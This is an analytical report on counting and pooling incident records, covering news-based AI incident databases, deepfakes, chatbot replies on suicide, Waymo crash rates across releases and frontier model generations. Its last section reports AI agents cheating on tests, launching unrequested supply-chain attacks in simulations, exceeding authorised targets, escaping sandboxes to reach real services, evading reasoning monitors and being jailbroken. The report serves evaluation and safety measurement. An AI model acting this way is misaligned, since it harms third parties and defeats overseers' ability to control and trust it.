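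The self-driving car data contain 75 incidents and 565 media reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days because a few reports came very late, but the fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days. By that curve, 59% of the incidents that will ever reach the record do so within a month, and 88% within a year. An analyst would therefore divide the count for incidents a month old by 0.59 to estimate how many will eventually be recorded. This correction leaves a count of zero unchanged, and 57% of the months had no reports. It also can't recover incidents that nobody ever reports.

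California provides a rare check on the results. Companies that test self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the state's collision reports. They say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly series was 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months never produced a significant correlation.

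The phases matched in 15% of months, against 10% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.06. Some mismatch was unavoidable, because California had collisions in every month but the database had no incident in 46 of the 85, so those 46 could not match. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. The news record may therefore contain a little information about the collisions, but far too little to replace the official reports.

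Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's mileage. The number of incidents was flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the rate per mile fell. They suggest that more driving, rather than greater danger, explains the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the database includes crashes outside California, whose miles are missing from the denominator. (Operators publish better mileage and crash data of their own.)

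They conclude that a statistical model can't determine the phase by itself and that experts who know the industry should determine it with the model's help. To demonstrate this, they left out Tesla's cars, which a human supervises, and read the remaining reports. From these they identified Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal after a serious accident in October 2023.

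This is useful information about exposure. But they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so their method could hardly have detected a rise in the rate. They acknowledge that it found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. They also did the reading themselves, after comparing the database with California's record, so nobody has yet shown that an independent panel would reach the same conclusion.

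### Deepfakes and a weak proxy for exposure

No regulator counts deepfake incidents or use. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by counting the stars, which work like bookmarks, that users had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to account for old tools falling out of use.

They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After the adjustments, the series jumps to a higher level in March 2022 and stays there for the remaining 43 months. They call the earlier period dormant and the later one endemic and unmitigated. The jump still appears when they change the half-life of the stars or several other settings.

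All these checks use the same GitHub stars, so they can't show whether the number of stars rises and falls with use. When someone turns a project into a simple phone app, thousands of people may use it without visiting GitHub. The adjusted rate would then rise even if each use were no more harmful than before. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result measures reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both projects date from 2023, a year after the jump.

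The media adjustment can hide a real increase in incidents, because more incidents also lead to more publicity. If deepfake fraud doubles and people therefore search for it twice as often, the adjustment can remove the whole increase.

The phase label also required judgement. Their standard rules classify the period since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but they changed this to unmitigated because they knew of no outside measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. Their reason may be sound, but a reader who sees only the label would not know that it overrides the rules.

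### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the phases, compare two periods and estimate only whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. If both rise, the problem is escalating. If exposure rises while harm per unit falls, it is mitigating. If exposure falls while harm per unit rises, it is concentrating, and if both fall, it is receding.

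The analyst first writes down exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. She then grades her evidence, ranking a complete official source first, an estimate combined from partial sources second and a range from experts third. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, she calls the trend unclassifiable.

Their main example concerns conversations in which American users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database was little help. It had two matching cases from 2024, while its 12 matching records from 2025 represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Almost all of the 2025 cases came from two articles that discussed the problem in general.

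Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to all American chatbot users, estimating that there were 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

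| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half, so they classify the trend as mitigating. After allowing for uncertainty, they give a weight of 59% to mitigating, 32% to unclassifiable and 10% to escalating.

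The fall in the harmful share depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The number of users and the 0.15% are used to calculate both harm and exposure, so errors in them mostly cancel when one is divided by the other. OpenAI ran the tests on deliberately difficult conversations with its own models, and they may not describe ordinary conversations or other companies' chatbots. The character chatbots popular with teenagers, for example, may behave quite differently. The result is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but that evidence covers only one company's products.

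Mengesha and colleagues also abstain on cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers don't publish how often they try, and most failed attempts go unreported. Abraham and colleagues had used GitHub stars to help assign deepfakes as a whole to a phase. For scams, at least, abstaining is easier to defend, because nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

### When a trend survives under-reporting

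An incomplete record can still show a trend. If y₁ and y₂ are the records from two periods, the ratio of the recorded rates is, on average, about

(y₂/E₂) / (y₁/E₁) ≈ (λ₂/λ₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If the reporting probability is the same in both periods, it cancels out of the ratio of the two rates, even if it is only 5%. The estimated trend isn't biased, but it is less precise because the analyst sees fewer incidents.

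If the reporting probability changes, the recorded trend changes too. The three generations of the invented AI agent had recorded rates of 6, 3 and 2 incidents per million hours. If staff had reported every incident in generation 1, half in generation 2 and a third in generation 3, the true rate would have been 6 in every generation. The apparent improvement would come entirely from less complete reporting, and none of the trend models could detect this.

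Modest improvements at each step between a harm and a database record could raise p substantially. Mengesha and colleagues list six such steps. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass it on to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition. If 60% of cases pass each step, 4.7% reach the record. If 70% pass each step, 11.8% do, which is 2.5 times as many.

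The overall reporting probability can also shift when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose journalists report 90% of serious incidents and 5% of minor ones. A year with 10 serious and 190 minor incidents produces about 18.5 records. If the next year has 5 serious and 195 minor incidents, it produces about 14.3. Records fall by 23%, though the total number of incidents is the same. Journalists are also more likely to report the first case of a new harm than the hundredth.

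To guard against incomplete reporting, an analyst can follow one narrow kind of event that is hard to hide, as Bizet and colleagues did with automatic shutdowns of French reactors. If she has two independent lists of the same kind of incident, she can also estimate how complete each one is. Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 24 appear on both. Then A contains 60% of the incidents on B. If it also contains 60% of all incidents, there were about 100. But Mengesha and colleagues think that the two large AI databases draw mostly on the same sources, so their overlap would make both look more complete than they are.

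She can also state how much the reporting probability would have to change to overturn her conclusion. If records rose by 70% while exposure tripled, the rate fell unless the reporting probability dropped by at least 43%. Readers can then judge whether such a drop is plausible. If she knows only that reporting may have halved or doubled, the change in the rate is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, however many records she has.

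### New reporting laws

Mandatory reporting should raise the reporting probability, perhaps suddenly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. In April 2026, Santoro expected the reporting rules to take effect that August. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Most reporting on these systems should therefore begin on those dates, which could produce two jumps in the reporting probability instead of one.

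The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a few frontier developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Such events should be rare enough that we will learn little about any trend from the first few reports.

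None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so the jumps may appear in confidential files but not in public databases. If a regulator later released its files, a public database could gain years of incidents at once.

A shorter reporting delay can temporarily raise the number of reports even if incidents are no more frequent. Suppose ten incidents happen every month and each takes six months to reach the record. A new law then requires new incidents to be reported immediately. For the next six months, the record receives ten old incidents and ten new ones each month, and then it returns to ten. Counts by report date therefore double and then halve. Counting by incident date avoids this.

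A change in the reporting probability is harder to correct. If a law causes the change, the analyst knows when it took effect, so she can allow for a change point on that date and estimate the trend separately before and after it. But if safety also changed on that date, perhaps because the same law tightened safety rules, she can't distinguish the two effects.

Keeping the old source running unchanged alongside the new one would help. If news reports yield 30 incidents in a year and mandatory reports yield 240, an analyst could multiply the earlier news counts by eight to join the two series. This works only if the news had always covered about an eighth of the incidents. In California, the share that reached the news varied so much from month to month that the two series were barely correlated. A factor estimated from one year may therefore not fit earlier years.

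## What do driverless cars show about pooling across software versions?

Driverless cars have better public incident data than most AI systems. Operators measure exposure in miles, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Companies update the software often, so an analyst always has to decide how much the older miles count. But IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute that insurers fund, points out that companies don't have to report their miles. Only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

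### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, n miles without a death bring the 95% upper bound down to about 3/n deaths per mile. Setting this bound equal to the human rate gives

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

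A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years.

The formula uses the same death rate for every mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the argument assumes the system and its use don't change. Over 12.5 years a company would replace its software many times. A clean record would then support a claim about the average of all those versions, most of which the company would have retired.

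By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. This total doesn't settle the question, because the miles come from many software releases. Waymo's published results also don't separate fatal crashes from other serious ones, and the company says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths.

### Waymo's crash rates

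Waymo instead compares its cars' less severe outcomes with those of human drivers in the same areas. It takes data on human drivers' crashes from police records and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The counts and intervals below are calculated from its published rates, miles and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles | Exact 95% interval | Reduction |
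|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 82% |

The difference from human drivers is far too large to be due to chance, even for serious injuries. If we treat the human rate as known, the interval for the reduction in serious injuries runs from 85% to 99%. The gains vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than expected, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% rarer and made up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

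Earlier peer-reviewed studies found similar reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the second extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* itself compares types of crash without using mileage.

### Pooling cities and releases

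All these totals pool cities. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar across them, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and the chi-squared test used earlier for the three generations doesn't reject a common rate (p = 0.18). But the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, and the reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. The same test strongly rejects a common reduction. An analyst therefore has some grounds for pooling the crash rates, but the 82% reduction is an average that depends on where the cars drive, and it would fall if Waymo moved more of its driving to Los Angeles.

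The totals also pool every software release and vehicle generation. Waymo gives three reasons: recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, smaller groups would have less statistical power, and researchers routinely pool manufacturers when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. More than a third of the miles do date from 2026. But a study that pools manufacturers estimates a technology's average benefit, which can be high even if one product is bad. If releases in the second quarter of 2026 had doubled the injury rate, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

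Waymo treats the safety of each new release as a separate question and assesses it before deployment, using tests of the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations. It uses the crash record as a later check on that process. Its published comparison includes no test for a trend or for a difference between releases.

Outsiders can make a rough check by subtracting one cumulative total from the next. The city figures Waymo published for March 2026 add up to 220.6 million miles. EVwire reports that the cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than expected by then, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 155 crashes. Subtracting the earlier total leaves about 28 for the next 50.7 million miles, or between 23 and 33 allowing for rounding. A constant rate would have produced about 34. The crash rate in the newest quarter therefore looks about the same as the earlier rate or slightly lower.

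This check is limited because quarters do not line up with software releases and injuries can be discovered late. Waymo (2025) says in its release notes that it may change its methods as well as its data, so a difference between two totals can reflect a revision. Waymo publishes the day of each crash, which would allow a better test by date, but a test by release would also need the miles driven on each release.

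### An attempt to model versions

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied partial pooling to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, to help insurers set prices in cities where the cars have not yet driven. The model has a separate effect for each city and each software version, and one variant shares more information between cities with similar roads and traffic.

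The data contain almost no information about versions. The crash reports have only three version labels, one of which accounts for about 99% of the crashes, and the public mileage figures are not broken down by version. The fitted model still gives the dominant label a crash rate about 14 times that of an earlier one. The most likely reason is that cars with the dominant label drove far more miles.

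Jang's formula for forecasting crashes in a new city leaves out the version effect. It therefore predicts about 1.2 reported crashes per million miles for Boston, with an interval of 0.14 to 8.3. The four existing cities average 5.6, so 1.2 is probably far too low as a forecast for the current software.

Even the differences between cities are uncertain, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage. The paper divides the fleet's miles according to each city's share of all driving up to December 2025, which gives newer cities too few miles. Austin gets 7.3 million miles for the whole period, but Waymo's totals imply about 5 million there in the first three months of 2026 alone. Using the shares from those three months, the cities' rates would range from about 4.3 to 7.2 per million miles rather than from 2.9 to 10.2. Partial pooling predicted a left-out city's crashes much better than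 complete pooling did, but part of that advantage may come from errors in the mileage.

### Learning from disengagements

Test cars with a safety driver offer a more frequent event, the disengagement, in which the human takes over. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how Min and colleagues fitted a time-varying Poisson process to disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. Each car's rate is a shared curve multiplied by the miles that the car drove that day:

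λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

The curve λ₀(t) can follow changes in the software without anyone having to date the releases.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accepts such curves for planning but argues against basing safety decisions on them. As with nuclear precursors, the link between frequent events and severe ones can change. Disengagements may become rarer because the car needs less help, or because drivers have come to trust it too much. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) likewise warns that reliability-growth models can't be trusted in advance.

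### Criticism of the human comparison

IIHS made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that a person would normally have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of the crashes in that 22%, over about 50 million driverless miles, which is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 95% interval for the reduction is 59% to 75% if the human rate is treated as exact.

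The rate again varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across all four cities, close to Waymo's figure. This agreement is good support for Waymo's analysis, though both analyses depend on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

Critics can also object that the human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on current road safety, and that nobody publishes the miles driven by sober, attentive people. It also says that no public source covers a wide range of outcomes for professional drivers. However, Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used figures from a Californian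 regulator to compare crash rates in San Francisco, and found that supervised test cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers.

Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and sometimes carries nobody. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbags in its own vehicles deployed 95% less often than the human rate would predict, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

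### Reporting changes and recalls

Until 2025, according to IIHS, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. An amendment that year brought the reporting threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers, so any trend in the total number of reported crashes has a break in 2025.

The break could be large. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. If the amendment had removed half of these from an otherwise unchanged record, the reported rate would have fallen by about a fifth with no improvement in safety. Injuries and airbag deployments still have to be reported, so they are much more reliable to track across 2025. Jang's data begin in June 2025 and the IIHS data end in 2024, so their overall crash rates can't be joined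 into one series without an adjustment.

A recall is another possible change point. For a driverless car, a recall can be a software update, and its date is known before any analysis, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the break by looking at the data. But a company often recalls its cars after a run of similar crashes. Such a run is partly bad luck, so the count would tend to fall afterwards even if the update did nothing.

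Most fixes also target a narrow kind of crash. Suppose an update helps the cars avoid poles and gates. Waymo had only two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the crash count could hardly show whether the update worked. Engineers would have to check that by reproducing the fault in tests.

### Conservative inference applied to driving

Zhao and colleagues replaced the hidden assumption in the 275 million miles with stated beliefs. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before road testing, that its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts 90% on exactly that goal, 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles, and 10% just above the human rate of 1.09. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the company needs odds of 19 to 1 after n clean miles:

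0.9 e^(−0.0109n) / 0.1 e^(−1.09n) = 19, with n in hundreds of millions of miles

The company would need 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If it were only 10% confident in its goal at the start, it would need 476 million. This early confidence has to come from something other than driving, such as verifying a simple backup system that can bring the car to a safe stop.

They then replace the car's software after 69 million clean miles. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. These figures assume that nobody dies in the meantime. At Waymo's pace in mid-2026, 19 million miles takes about five weeks and 170 million takes ten months, so the argument is hard to sustain if the company updates the software often and has real doubts about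 each new version.

Zhao and colleagues give one engineering reason to treat successive software versions alike. If a backup system prevents most accidents and doesn't change, the car's overall accident rate may stay nearly constant while the driving software evolves. They call this only a first approximation, because new software can fail in ways the backup system wasn't designed to handle. They also cite an earlier study in which accident rates appeared constant over time, but don't consider it enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

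### Can the record check a new release?

Waymo now drives enough miles to quickly detect a large rise in the rate of crashes that cause any injury. From a rate of 0.67 such crashes per million miles, it would need about 17 million miles, or a month of driving, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It would need about 170 million miles, or ten months, for the same chance of detecting a fall of a quarter. Both figures assume that the whole fleet runs the new release and that the old rate is known. A company that updates its software before driving that far would have to judge several releases together.

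Severe crashes are so rare, with three in 271.3 million miles, that detecting a doubled rate would take about a billion miles. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace a billion would take about five years. Even if nobody had died during that quarter, its miles alone would support only an upper bound of 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

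An analyst could use injury crashes as precursors of severe ones, but the link between them is poorly known. Three of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were serious (1.6%, with an interval of 0.3% to 4.7%). A release that made injury crashes rarer but more violent could therefore raise the number of serious injuries for years before anyone could detect it in the counts. Pooling the releases supports a strong claim that Waymo's cars have, on average, injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers. For severe crashes in any one release, the safety case still depends on Waymo's testing and on the argument that the new software is no worse than the old.

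## Can incident records be pooled across generations of frontier AI models?

Every version of Waymo's software does the same job. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, change more from one generation to the next, and customers soon give a new model work that the old one couldn't do. Records from older models are therefore less relevant to the new one, but an analyst who excludes them has very little data left.

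Each model's incident record is short because developers replace models quickly. Between the spring and December of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published test results for four OpenAI models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose each model stays in service for six months and the true rate is one severe incident a year. A model then has a 61% chance of finishing its service without an incident, and that clean record would be consistent with a rate of up to six a year. If four such models had two incidents in two years, pooling their records would give an estimate of one a year, with an interval of 0.12 to 3.6.

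Developers also keep part of the system when they replace the model. OpenAI uses regression tests to check new models against earlier findings about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safety rules), and it has worked to preserve its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Safeguards that carry over could keep the incident rate similar even when the model changes, as with a driverless car's backup system.

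### What has to stay the same

Pooling counts requires a single definition of an incident. GPT-5.6 Sol alone has three published rates for going out of bounds. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant taking any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). In later AISI simulations, Sol completed an attack nobody had asked for in 6.3% of runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time (quoted in Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

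GPT-6 Astra scored 29.2% in the AISI simulations and 0% on OpenAI's measure. The rate in AISI's simulations more than quadrupled from Sol to Astra, but an analyst who compared OpenAI's figure for Sol with AISI's figure for Astra would find a fall of 39%.

Pooled records also have to use the same unit of exposure. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports 17 different units across 102 evaluations of AI agents, including a single tool call and a minute of clock time. The choice of unit affects the comparison when models work at different speeds. In one AISI test, the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If both had the same chance of an incident per run, the newer model's rate per hour would be 2.8 times as high.

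An unchanged monitor might catch fewer incidents than before, because newer models may be able to evade it. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitoring of written reasoning when testers instructed it to. Delays in detection and disclosure also leave records incomplete. Bouke describes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 98 days after the event. When OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), three weeks before the disclosure, the public record of its previous models still lacked this incident.

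The old and new models should also be doing similar work in similar settings. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke collected, 12 came from evaluations, six from internal tests and only one from ordinary deployment. In the other three, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation environment. In 19 of the 22, an environment that should have been isolated had an open connection to the internet. If developers close those connections, the number of such incidents should fall sharply, but customers who deliberately give their agents internet access would see little benefit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a frontier system's capabilities also depend on its prompts, tools and the systems around it, so an hour of using the same model may carry different risks for different customers.

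### Capability and safety practice change together

Suppose all these conditions hold. The analyst can then extend the log-linear trend by giving safety practice and capability separate effects:

log λ_g = α + s × g + c × g + ε_g

Here g is the number of steps since generation 1, s is the effect of better safety practice per generation, c is the effect of greater capability, and ε_g is the generation's own deviation. Since s and c both multiply g, the equation is the same as

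log λ_g = α + (s + c) × g + ε_g

We can estimate only the sum from the record, however many incidents it contains, for the same reason that we can't separate the effects of age, calendar year and start year.

In the invented agent's record, the incident rate changed by a factor of 0.54 per generation. The table gives three explanations that fit this change equally well, along with generation 4's incident rate per million hours if safety practice stops improving while capability keeps growing.

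| Effect of safety practice | Effect of capability | Combined | Generation 4 if safety practice stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.54 | none | × 0.54 | 1.7 |
| × 0.27 | × 2 | × 0.54 | 3.5 |
| × 0.68 | × 0.8 | × 0.54 | 1.4 |

The earlier forecast of 0.94 assumes that both effects continue unchanged. A developer could break that assumption by cutting its safety team or releasing a model with a much larger gain in capability than the last one.

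Greater capability could raise or lower the incident rate. A more capable model may succeed at a harmful action that its predecessor would have failed to carry out. In the AISI test with the long runs, models had to take control of a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The network had no human defenders, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. Still, the results are strong evidence that some incidents became possible between one generation and the next.

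But a more capable model may also have less reason to break the rules. In one OpenAI evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents set up an unauthorised message board during this evaluation, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it came from those 198. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. At that ratio, a new model that could solve half of the 198 would cut the number of tasks discussed by about 45%, even if it behaved no better on either kind of task. The reduction might not last, because evaluators tend to replace solved tasks with harder ones.

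OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability and set out the safeguards required at that level. If incidents rise or fall after the model's release, it won't be possible to tell from the count alone how much of the change came from the model and how much from the safeguards.

### How to separate the two effects

An experiment can separate the model from the safeguards around it by testing each model with each set of safeguards. These invented figures give the share of test runs that end in an incident:

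| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 1% |
| New model | 8% | 2% |

The new model doubles the rate, and the new safeguards cut it by three quarters. In real use, the developer would normally see only the old model with old safeguards and the new model with new ones, so it would record a fall from 4% to 2% and might conclude that the new model was safer.

The fourth combination, the new model with the new safeguards, needs its own test. The equation assumes that the effects multiply, which gives 8% × 1/4, or 2%. If the new model can get around the new safeguards, the true figure might be 6%, and the equation would need an interaction term.

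Changing the safeguards while keeping the model is the easier experiment. In a study that Bouke reviews, researchers gave GPT-5 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 54% of them. When the researchers let it flag a task for a human instead, the share fell to 9%. Someone reading an ordinary incident record could easily attribute such a drop to a better model rather than to the change in procedure.

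Developers train models to respect limits, and this training is part of safety practice. A new model has new training as well as new capabilities, so comparing it with an older model under identical safeguards measures the effects of both together. To separate them, a developer would have to train the same base model in different ways and compare the results.

Bouke suggests another division:

chance of an incident per attempt = chance that the agent tries something out of bounds × chance that the environment lets it succeed

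In one study, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried one out in 41%, so the environment stopped them in about half of the runs where they tried. Estimating both how often agents try and how often they succeed requires a record of blocked attempts, and only 11 of the 102 evaluations scored the two separately. Incident reports are even less useful, because they describe the attempt that succeeded and rarely count the ones before it. The two rates also aren't fully independent, since an agent may try more often when it notices a weak barrier.

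After a release, a developer could also assign customers at random to the old or new model and monitor both groups in the same way. This would remove differences in calendar time and use, but it could require a lot of data. If the old model has 2 incidents per million agent-hours and the new one has 4, each needs about 12 million agent-hours for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Are later models safer?

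Repeated tests give mixed evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the clearest case of deterioration. Before Astra's release, AISI used simulated cybersecurity tests to see whether the model would attack targets outside the test without being asked. Another AI system simulated the environment, so no real target could be affected. AISI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that should block such activity.

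GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and Astra did so in 29.2%. If AISI ran Sol and Astra equally often, it ran each at least 48 times, because 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs are the smallest counts that give both percentages. Even with only 48 runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time if the runs were independent.

The test's main weakness, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. The test's automated replies also complicate the comparison between models. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. If a person had said no, Astra's rate might have been lower, while the older models' rates would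 have been the same. Ambiguity can't explain every attack, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to exclude those targets.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, the rate of going beyond the authorised target fell from 48% for Sol to 0% for Astra. OpenAI also says its evaluations show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI was testing its own product, and Socket criticises the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. But the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because a model can follow ordinary limits more reliably and still do worse in an unusual situation.

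Safeguards have also improved on at least one measure. The time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about 40-fold, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025. The testers still found a way around the protections of every system they tested.

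When different kinds of incident have different trends, a trend fitted to the total can give a very inaccurate forecast. Suppose one kind halves with each generation and another quadruples. If generation 1 has 20 incidents of the first kind and 5 of the second, generation 2 has 10 and 20. The total rises by a fifth, from 25 to 30, so a log-linear forecast for generation 3 is 36. The actual total would be 5 + 80 = 85. An analyst should therefore pool records separately for each kind, even though each trend is then fitted to fewer incidents.

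### From test results to incidents in use

The 29.2% is the share of runs that went wrong in a situation that AISI chose, with important safeguards off. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise and how often the safeguards fail:

incidents per run = chance of the situation × chance that the model attacks × chance that the safeguards fail

Suppose the situation arises in one of every 100,000 runs. If Sol's safeguards failed 5% of the time, its incident rate would be 0.00001 × 0.063 × 0.05, or 3.2 per 100 million runs. If Astra's stronger safeguards failed 1% of the time, its rate would be 2.9 per 100 million. The two models would be about equally safe in use, although Astra's test result is more than four times as high.

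The comparison would change if customers gave Astra more adventurous work and the situation arose twice as often. Safeguards could also get worse without anyone altering them. AISI suggests adding sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring to the standard filters, but warns that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

An analyst who assumes that the other factors haven't changed can use side-by-side tests to adjust an old incident rate. Generation 3 of the invented agent had 2 incidents per million hours. Suppose generation 4 misbehaves in 30 of 200 test runs and generation 3 in 20 of 200. The adjusted estimate for generation 4 is 2 × 30/20, or 3 per million hours. Its approximate 95% interval is 0.7 to 13, compared with 0.5 to 8 for generation 3 by the same approximation. The tests add little to the uncertainty, most of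 which comes from generation 3 having only two incidents. The larger risk, which the interval doesn't include, is that the tests don't resemble real use.

### Longer runs have more chances to go wrong

A rate per run also depends on how long the run lasts. Bouke models a run as a series of attempts. After each one, the agent may finish the task properly, stop safely, cause an incident or continue. If e is the chance of an incident at each attempt and h is the chance that the run ends in any of the three ways, the chance of an incident within K attempts is

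(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

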